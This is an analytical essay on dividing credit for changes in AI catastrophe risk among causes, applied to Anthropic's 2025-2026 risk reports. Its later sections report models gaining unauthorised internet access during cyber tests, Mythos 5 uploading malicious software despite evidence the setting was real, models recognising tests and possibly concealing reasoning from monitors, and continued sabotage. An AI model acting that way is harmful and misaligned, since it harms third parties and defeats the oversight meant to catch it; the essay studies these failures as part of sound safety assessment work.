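At a bar of 0.001, removing either the technique or the security would leave the system uncovered, so each gets full credit, for a total of 200 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that when two people's acts are both necessary for a harm, courts commonly hold each liable for all of it. That may be a sensible way to decide whom a victim can sue, but it doesn't divide the credit between the technique and the security.

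At a bar of 0.003, either the technique or the security is enough on its own to cover the system. Neither passes the but-for test, because the system would still be covered without it, but the system would not be covered if both were missing. The same puzzle arises in law when two fires join and burn down a house that each would have destroyed alone. The but-for test implies that neither fire was the cause, which judges have found absurd.

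One repair is to count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Each fire then counts as a cause, and so do both safety measures. But this definition only identifies the causes and doesn't determine each one's share of the credit.

Timing can also affect which cause gets credit. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, only the earlier fire is a cause. Similarly, if the company tightened its security in January and adopted the technique in June, the system was already covered at the looser bar by June. The technique didn't change the verdict, although it did provide a backup in case the security failed.

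At a bar of 0.0022, only the technique passes the but-for test, since it would be enough alone and the security would not. The technique gets all the credit because it divides risk by 5, the security divides it by 4, and the bar happens to fall between the two results. Whether a technique made the difference therefore depends on the bar, as does whether a premise is load-bearing. But the technique's share of the reduction in log risk is 54 percent at every bar.

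The but-for test also requires a decision about what would have happened instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a defendant who destroys a ship's life preserver before a sailor drowns. We have to imagine a world without that act, and in some such worlds heavy seas destroy the life preserver anyway. Without the alignment technique, the company might have released the same model, spent the money on more security, or kept the model for its own staff. If it would have kept the model in-house, and could have argued that the in-house system was safe, then the technique's contribution was to make a wider release possible. An assessor should say which alternative they are assuming.

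### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value divides credit into shares that add up to the whole. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn something together and have to divide it. To apply it here, an assessor adds the causes one at a time, records how much each contributes, and averages each cause's contributions over every possible order. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) notes that this averaging removes the arbitrariness of picking one order.

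Let *v* be 1 if the system is covered and 0 if it is not. The technique's credit is then

½[*v*(technique) − *v*(neither)] + ½[*v*(both) − *v*(security)].

At a bar of 0.001, coverage requires both measures, so the one added last gets the credit. The technique is last in one of the two orders, so its credit is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. At a bar of 0.003, either measure is enough alone, so the one added first gets the credit, and the technique's credit is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. At a bar of 0.0022, the technique gets all the credit.

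With *n* causes, the credit of cause *i* is

Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* of the other causes, and |*S*| is the number of causes in the group. The term in the first brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*.

The same rule can divide the overlap in the earlier example. The technique's effect, in logarithms, is 1.609 if it comes first and 1.099 if it comes after the security, for an average of 1.354. The security's average effect is 1.131. The two averages now add up to the combined reduction of 2.485, and the technique's share is still about 54 percent.

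According to *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), only the Shapley value has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total; a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing; two causes that always make the same difference get the same share; and if a measure is the sum of two others, a cause's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two. These requirements are reasonable, but they don't make the result uniquely fair. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham teach in *The Shapley Value* that a fair division depends on how one defines fairness.

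The technique's half is a share of the credit, not a 50 percent chance that the technique was the real cause. It also doesn't predict what would happen if the company stopped using the technique. Dropping it would end coverage at the stricter bar but not at the looser one. A manager deciding whether to keep paying for a measure needs the but-for answer, because the same Shapley value can go with opposite decisions.

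The shares also depend on how finely the assessor lists the causes. Suppose the security consists of an alarm and a guard who responds to it, each useless without the other. Coverage at the stricter bar then requires the technique, the alarm and the guard, so each gets a third of the credit. The technique's share has fallen from a half to a third, although only the list has changed. A variant called the Owen value divides the credit among groups of causes before dividing it within each group. Koh (2026) uses it in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* to separate a model's effect from the effects of many individual variables. Here, with the alarm and the guard grouped together, it would give the technique a half and the other two a quarter each. Someone still has to choose the groups, and should do so before seeing the resulting shares.

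### Technique progress as whatever is left over

It would be easier to measure everything except the technique and credit the technique with whatever remained. Economists measure productivity in a similar way, following a 1957 paper by Robert Solow. They subtract the part of a country's output growth that is due to more workers and more equipment, and treat the rest as growth in productivity.

In the invented example, an assessor who knows that the risk halved, that capability multiplied it by 10 and that security divided it by 4 can infer that the technique divided it by 5. But if the tests miss part of what the new model can do, the assessor might measure the capability factor as 5. The technique would then appear to have divided the risk by only 2.5, and its share of the reduction would fall from 54 to 40 percent. If the measured capability factor were only 2, the technique would appear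 to have had no effect.

The error can also make the technique look more effective than it is. A company that compares an old model's score on a weak test with a new model's score on a better one, as in the earlier four-score example, will overestimate the rise in capability, so its remainder will be too large. The remainder also includes the effect of any cause the assessor left off the list. If the company also halved the risk by limiting who could use the model, and the assessor didn't count this, a technique that divides risk by 2.5 will appear to divide it by 5.

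Economists can check for this kind of contamination because, under Solow's assumptions, a change in demand for a product shouldn't affect the productivity remainder of the industry that makes it. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* tests this prediction and finds that it fails in many industries, probably because firms have market power and produce more cheaply at larger scale. An assessor can do a similar check. If the remainder is large whenever a company restricts access and small whenever it doesn't, it probably includes the effect of the restrictions.

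Statisticians can measure a country's output, but nobody can observe the annual chance of a catastrophe, so safety assessors have to rely on an estimate. If the company arrived at its figure of 0.0005 by assuming that the technique divides attempts by 5, an assessor who subtracts the other causes will just recover the 5 that the company assumed. The remainder is informative only if the estimate of total risk comes from evidence that doesn't assume the technique's effect.

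Research on algorithms gives some idea of how large the unexplained remainder can be. Earlier work estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. They suggest several possible sources, including better selection of training data and errors in their own extrapolations, but don't attribute the gap to any one of them. The total is also uncertain. By the standard estimate, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly reduction for models from 2023 to 2025, though it also counts improvements made after the initial training.

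It is safer to measure the technique's effect directly, by comparing models trained with and without it, and to report any remainder as unexplained.

### When the mix of uses changes

Incident rates can rise or fall because people change what they use a model for. In another invented example, people use a company's models for conversation and for agent work, and agent work has a higher incident rate.

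| Use | Share of tasks, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Incidents per million tasks, year 1 | Incidents, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 80% | 40% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agents | 20% | 60% | 10 | 5 |
| Overall | 100% | 100% | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The rate halved for both uses, but the overall rate rose. Someone who saw only the overall rate might conclude that the year's alignment work had failed.

Demographers and economists have a standard way of separating the two effects. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to their make-up, such as their ages, and a part due to different death rates among similar people. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published regression-based versions for wage gaps. People now often call the method the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*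 (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's version is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder one.

For each use, the assessor multiplies the change in its share by its average incident rate over the two years, and the change in its incident rate by its average share. Summed across uses, the shift towards agents added 2.7 incidents per million tasks and the lower rates removed 2.3, for a net rise of 0.4. With only two factors, this averaging gives the same answer as the Shapley value. If the assessor instead uses year 1 as the reference for both, the new mix adds 3.6 and the lower rates remove 1.4. The interaction between the two changes removes the other 1.8, because rates fell most for agents, whose share grew.

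Only the fall in rates could be due to an alignment technique, and even that part includes the effects of anything the comparison didn't account for. Agents might have caused fewer incidents because they behaved better, because monitors stopped more incidents, or because people gave them easier tasks. Oaxaca interpreted the corresponding part of the wage gap between men and women as an estimate of discrimination, which is correct only if the comparison accounted for every other relevant difference.

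### When one cause helps produce another

Credit is easiest to divide when each cause acts separately. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Physicists can ask which contributes more, because a separate law gives the size of each force. Northcott, in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes that genes and environment, by contrast, are so entangled in any one individual's traits that most people accept that neither deserves particular credit, although one may explain more of the variation across a population.

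The effects of capability gains and alignment research can be hard to separate because capable models help with the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a possible programme in which copies of one generation of AI agents work with people on alignment techniques for the next, and people hand over more of the work with each generation. The rise in capability would then make the next model more dangerous and also help produce the technique used to restrain it.

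Suppose researchers using only the old models would have found a technique that divides attempts by 2, and with the new models' help they found the one that divides attempts by 5. The extra factor of 2.5 required both the research project and the more capable models. Leaving security aside, the risk doubles overall, but the division of credit depends on the order in which we make the changes.

| Method | Effect of capability | Effect of research |
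|---|---|---|
| Capability changes first | × 10 | ÷ 5 |
| Research changes first | × 4 | ÷ 2 |
| Shapley value, using logarithms | × 6.3 | ÷ 3.2 |

*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares the Shapley value with an alternative that follows the causal order, changing each cause only after the causes that influence it. Here capability comes first, so the research gets credit for the whole fivefold reduction. This is the right figure for a funder who wants to know what the project achieved, given that the new models were coming anyway. The fourfold increase in the second row is the right figure for someone asking whether greater capability was good for safety. The faster research offset some of the danger, but far from all. The Shapley figures fall between these two and don't answer either question.

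A technique's effect may also depend on how capable the model is. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over an older design was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. If an alignment technique's effect varied as much, no single number would describe it. A technique that cuts attempts fivefold in a small model might do better or worse in a frontier model, so an assessor should measure it in a model as capable as the one the safety argument covers.

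There is already evidence that models can do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and built on each other's results. For every failure, their best method also improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

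These results don't show how much the models sped up alignment research, which Chen and colleagues say is hard to measure. The researchers had up to eight hours each and no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts. To estimate what people would have achieved without the new models, someone would need to give a comparable team the same chance to experiment without them. That comparison will become harder to arrange as more researchers rely on AI for their daily work.

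## Applying the method to Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

Between October 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic published five assessments of the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. The company asked roughly the same question each time and gave many of its reasons, so the series is a good place to try the method.

| Published | Main models | Rating of the risk |
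|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The rating rose in April, mainly because of greater capability, and again in August, mainly because of what people had learned about existing models. Worse alignment was not the main cause of either increase.

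### From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic (2025) wrote the October report as a pilot of the reports it expected to need for models that crossed a certain threshold in AI research. Opus 4 had not crossed it, so the company's policy did not depend on the result.

The argument has three main claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions, although it might still misbehave in rare cases.

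Anthropic's confidence in Opus 4's goals depended on two capability limits, the model's unreliability and its poor concealment. The company wrote that its fairly simple safeguards and alignment assessments were effective because the model was weak.

Anthropic considered whether Opus 4 might be faking its unreliability, and thought this very unlikely. It had worked hard to train the model to be more reliable, and reliability had improved gradually across generations. If Opus 4 was faking, models must have gone quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable and also able and willing to hide it. Anthropic was less sure of its concealment tests, because better prompting might have raised the model's scores noticeably.

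In the pilot, Anthropic also predicted how its argument would fail, expecting that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of its assessments and safeguards. While METR was still reviewing the report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave an early sign of this by recognising tests.

In February, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. The argument relied on the same four things as the pilot report's: limits on capability, a lack of dangerous goals, experience with earlier models, and safeguards. If "very low" meant the same thing in both reports, coverage had grown, because a safety argument now worked for a stronger model at the same level of risk.

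It is hard to tell what caused this growth. By the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic was using newer kinds of alignment training, which may have helped. But the case for Opus 4.6 still relied on the claim that the model was bad at concealment, which METR was uncertain about. Some of the growth may have occurred only because the old inability argument could already cover more capable models. If the methods of October 2025 would have been enough to argue that a model as capable as Opus 4.6 was safe, that part of the growth should not be credited to new techniques.

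### A better-aligned model with a higher risk

Claude Mythos Preview was a much bigger change. In its system card, Anthropic describes a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Opus 4 had been unreliable after tens of minutes of independent work. Mythos Preview could do many kinds of work that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. The two descriptions use different measures of time, but one of the pilot's three main claims clearly no longer held for the strongest model.

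In its April update, Anthropic reported several changes that affected the risk in different directions.

| Change since Opus 4.6 | Label | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model appears to be the best aligned that Anthropic has released | Propensity | Lower |
| Monitoring and the alignment assessment have improved | Safeguard, propensity | Lower |
| Only a small group of customers can use the model | Terms of release | Lower |
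| The model is much more capable, especially at software and cybersecurity | Capability limit | Higher |
| People let it do more work by itself | Terms of release | Higher |
| The jump from the previous model is larger, so experience with earlier models is a weaker guide | Earlier models | Higher |
| Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security | Safeguard, propensity | Higher |

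Anthropic concluded that the overall risk had gone up. The more the new safety techniques reduced the risk, the more other changes must have increased it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that better training halved the chance that the model attempts serious harm, and that better monitoring halved the chance that an attempt succeeds. Together, these improvements would cut the risk to a quarter, so other changes must have multiplied it by more than four for it to rise overall.

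Most of that opposing effect comes from capability. Anthropic explains that skill at software and cybersecurity makes the model better at getting around restrictions. A more capable model also gets more independent work, and a large jump in capability makes experience with earlier models less relevant. The errors in the company's processes are a separate cause. Anthropic didn't think the errors posed significant safety risks at this level of capability, but it said the same standard of care would be insufficient for stronger models.

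So the April report is good evidence that capability outweighed progress in technique, but weaker evidence of how large that progress was. Anthropic itself judged Mythos Preview "best aligned", but in one outside test, by AISI, the model was more likely than Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage that was already under way. Anthropic had reviewed its training tasks for ways to cheat and fixed many of them, but still trained the model on some problematic tasks that the review missed. Its experiments in deliberately producing misaligned models used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were so much weaker than Mythos Preview that Anthropic had limited confidence in applying the results to it.

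Coverage did not shrink, although the risk rose. If the bar is "very low" risk, Mythos Preview still met it, so Anthropic could argue for the safety of a much more capable model than it could in February. But the setting was narrower, so the update doesn't show that a general release would have met the same bar.

Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic narrowed one of its assurances without changing the rating. It had originally written that it would have to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". In the revised version, it promises an achievable path to significant improvement only for the kinds of alignment failure already seen in Mythos Preview.

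The rating may also have left out the danger that misalignment could spread among copies of a model while people are using it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses this danger in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. It largely agrees with Anthropic's analysis of the danger, but points out that Anthropic's later sections on overall risk never refer to it. Including it might not have changed the rating, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic took it into account.

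### Two ratings for Mythos 5

Mythos 5 followed in June. METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. It also solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR couldn't use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's ability, but thought the results were consistent with roughly on-trend improvement.

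In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the alignment risk "very low". In its August risk report, which covered Mythos 5 and Model 2 together, it rated the risk "low". Since Mythos 5 appears in both assessments, a change in that model's capability can't explain the increase.

Model 2 could explain part of it. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index. The gap was wider on a test of finding the causes of problems Anthropic's researchers had already solved, where Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Anthropic wrote that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which had raised the risk but left it "very low".

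Anthropic gave a different reason for the new rating. Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In Zvi's account, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. On this explanation, the August increase was a change in knowledge and had the same cause Anthropic later gave for its rating of Claude Fable 5.1.

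### How the incidents changed the evidence

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. These tests ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. On 4 August, AISI reported its own incident with Mythos 5.

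The three incidents were evidence about how the models behave. Anthropic was most concerned about the one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload malicious software to a public repository. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. If a model's written reasoning can't be taken at face value, monitoring that relies on it is also less reassuring.

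The incidents also showed that Anthropic could miss serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a group of tests that had also had internet access, and that this group contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

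The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened before the February report. In both February and April, Anthropic treated the absence of warning signs from earlier models as evidence that its training tended not to produce dangerous goals, unaware that this worrying event had happened. An assessor should mark those arguments as less well supported than they seemed, but not as unsound, because the incident doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had a hidden goal.

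Anthropic's account of what caused the incidents changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. On 31 August, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An assessor should therefore treat the developer's stated cause as useful evidence, but not as final.

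The August rating came before most of this analysis. According to The Next Web, the report, which Anthropic published on 14 August, covered events up to 15 July, before either disclosure. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's incident, and it published its assessment of them ten weeks later. It raised the rating because it had reasons for doubt, though it did not yet know how serious they were.

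### Eight claims and the one that supports the others

The August report sets out Anthropic's argument more formally than earlier reports did. It divides accidental misalignment into three kinds: misalignment Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is *P* × *H* × *U*, where *P* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *H* is the expected harm if it does and nothing stops it, and *U* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total risk from accidental misalignment on the listed pathways is the sum of the three products.

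Anthropic then makes eight claims. The table condenses them and gives an estimate of how much each depends on the first.

| Claim | Dependence on the first claim |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Partial. Anthropic has seen models misbehave to finish tasks, but has found no sign of hidden aims |
| 3. Severe unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Heavy. Anthropic expects that earlier models or the alignment assessment would have revealed it |
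| 4. Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment in particular situations is low | Heavy, for similar reasons |
| 5. Safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Heavy. Somebody has to notice at least one attempt |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Heavy. The model would already have escaped notice once |
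| 7. Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong | Slight |
| 8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Partial. The culprit, who could be an AI system, would have to get past monitoring |

Anthropic accepts much of this. According to Zvi, it concedes that many of the other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

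An invented example illustrates how much this could matter, with harm defined as the chance of a catastrophe. If the models have strong covert capabilities, a clean assessment is weaker evidence that they are aligned, so unknown misalignment is more likely, and safeguards fail more often.

| Kind of misalignment | *P* × *H* × *U* if covert capabilities are weak | Risk | *P* × *H* × *U* if they are strong | Risk |
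|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.1% × 10% | 0.01% | 100% × 0.1% × 50% | 0.05% |
| Unknown, in many situations | 0.1% × 20% × 50% | 0.01% | 2% × 20% × 90% | 0.36% |
| Unknown, in particular situations | 10% × 0.5% × 10% | 0.005% | 20% × 0.5% × 50% | 0.05% |
| Total | | 0.025% | | 0.46% |

The total is about 18 times as high if the first claim is false. Let *q* be the probability that it is false. The overall risk is then

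0.025% + *q* × 0.435%.

If *q* is 5 percent, the risk is about 0.047 percent. If new evidence raises *q* to 20 percent, the risk rises to 0.112 percent, above a threshold of 0.1 percent. Greater uncertainty alone can therefore raise a rating, even if the models haven't changed and nobody has caught one hiding anything. Anthropic published no such figures, however, and its doubts weren't confined to the first claim.

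Covert capability depends on the oversight Anthropic uses. Better oversight makes the first claim easier to defend even if models keep their abilities, which would count as technique progress on the broad view of alignment research. But if models improve at concealment faster than Anthropic improves at detecting it, the company could lose most of its argument at once.

The evidence for the first claim comes largely from tests in which models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising what they did. Zvi thinks the claim is probably true for now. He worries that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise such tests, which would make a poor result less informative, but evidence from inside the models reassures him somewhat. He also expects sudden changes. A model that understood the consequences of being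 caught might not use an ability until long after acquiring it, so the absence of attempts would be weak evidence that it could not succeed.

### METR's October review and Zvi's objections

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and did not alter their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarises the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

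METR had seen more material for the earlier reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. METR (2026) also received unredacted text and other information about Opus 4.6. Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, but they can't easily find out whether the evidence is complete. This limitation was important here because the summer's incidents had shown that Anthropic's own information was incomplete.

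If a company can veto unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look better than reviews in general, so readers can infer less from them. Here the published review criticised Anthropic's methods, so the company was at least not blocking all criticism.

Zvi, an outside reader, objects to several of the report's claims. He rejects the claim that Anthropic considered enough dangers. Anthropic lists eight pathways and explains why each is unlikely to lead to catastrophe, but it chose the pathways itself and then prepared for them, so success against those eight is little evidence of safety from a danger that nobody has listed. He also points out that the report concentrates on deliberate sabotage and excludes harm from honest mistakes, although recent incidents at OpenAI had shown how an AI system could cause serious damage as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

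Zvi is sceptical of the safeguards too. Misalignment that occurred across many situations and remained unknown would already have got past the company's checks, so he doubts that other checks would stop it. Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would have to make many attempts and would be caught at least once. Zvi replies that staff already see and tolerate some misbehaviour, so a dangerous attempt might not stand out. This objection seems particularly strong after a summer in which Anthropic found serious incidents only by searching old transcripts.

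Zvi also objects that the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total can't be "very low", whatever the other claims show. If he is right, the August argument could never have supported a better rating than "low", even without the incidents. Anthropic's stated reason would then have been enough to produce the rating, but the rating would have been no better without it.

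Zvi leans towards a rating of "medium". He still thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely, but he had expected stronger arguments from Anthropic and became modestly less confident after reading the ones it gave. His rating differs from METR's by one word, but nobody has defined the scale, so the difference may be more about wording than about how much danger they see.

### Mythos 5.2

In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, the next model in the line, mainly from information that Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic was able to edit the summary.

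Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low" in November, the same rating as in August. The model was more capable than its predecessors and much less likely to break out of its sandbox than Mythos 5, but it also suspected more often that it was being tested. If "low" meant the same thing in both months, Anthropic had extended a safety argument to a more capable model. Better training is a plausible reason, because break-outs fell so much.

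The risk may also have risen within the range that "low" covers, as it had within "very low" in April. Or "low" may have been more cautious than necessary in August, when Anthropic believed its arguments still supported "very low". A more dangerous model could then have received the same rating in November. The unchanged rating doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Causes and confidence

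This table brings together the likely causes at each step. Confidence refers to the explanation, not to the safety of the model.

| Step | Rating | Most likely causes | Cause Anthropic gives | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 | Almost unchanged | Greater capability, offset by better training or by margin left in the old argument | None for the change | Low |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Higher, still "very low" | Greater capability and more independent use outweighed better alignment and monitoring | Greater capability and more independent use, partly offset by better alignment and monitoring | High for the direction, low for the amounts |
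| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, in June | Still "very low" | Roughly on-trend gain in capability, with an unknown offset | None for the change | Low |
| Mythos 5 in June to Mythos 5 and Model 2 in August | "Very low" to "low" | New knowledge from the incidents, with a possible small effect from Model 2 | Greater uncertainty after the incidents | Fairly high |
| August report to Mythos 5.2 | Still "low" | Greater capability, offset by better behaviour or hidden by the breadth of the rating | None for the change | Low |

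The explanations are best supported for the two steps where the rating got worse. When the rating stays the same, several opposing changes may have cancelled out, and Anthropic has less reason to explain what happened. But alignment research might deserve the most credit at the steps with an unchanged rating, since a technique that exactly offsets a rise in capability leaves the rating where it was.

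The reports do not compare the risk from a model with and without a particular technique at any of the five steps. An assessor could ask Anthropic for that comparison, or at least for an estimate of what each rating would have been with the previous year's training and monitoring. This estimate would be rough, but it would address the question directly.

### Limits of the series

Verbal ratings don't show how much a risk has changed. In the pilot, Anthropic explained that its staff didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on a numerical estimate. Suppose that "very low" means anything below 0.1 percent and "low" means anything from there to 1 percent. A ninefold rise from 0.01 to 0.09 percent would then leave the rating unchanged, while a rise from 0.09 to 0.11 percent would change it. The executive summary of the Mythos 5 system card mistakenly gave the alignment risk as "low"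 until 25 June, when Anthropic corrected it to match the "very low" in the main text. Someone who had relied on the uncorrected summary would have seen no increase in August.

Anthropic also wrote every argument in the series, chose the evidence and decided what to call the result. Outside reviewers have usually tested Anthropic's case rather than gathering evidence and making their own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but Zvi notes that it had not when the report appeared.

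Greater access doesn't fully solve the problem, because outsiders may not be able to publish what they learn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different part of the August report and draws on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its overall conclusions and say which redactions mattered, but readers can't check how the evidence led to those conclusions.

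All five assessments come from one company, so they can't show whether other developers' ratings would change for the same reasons. Few comparable reports exist. Redwood Research credits Meta's report on its Muse Spark model with combining the evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control. A second such report from Meta would allow at least one comparison.
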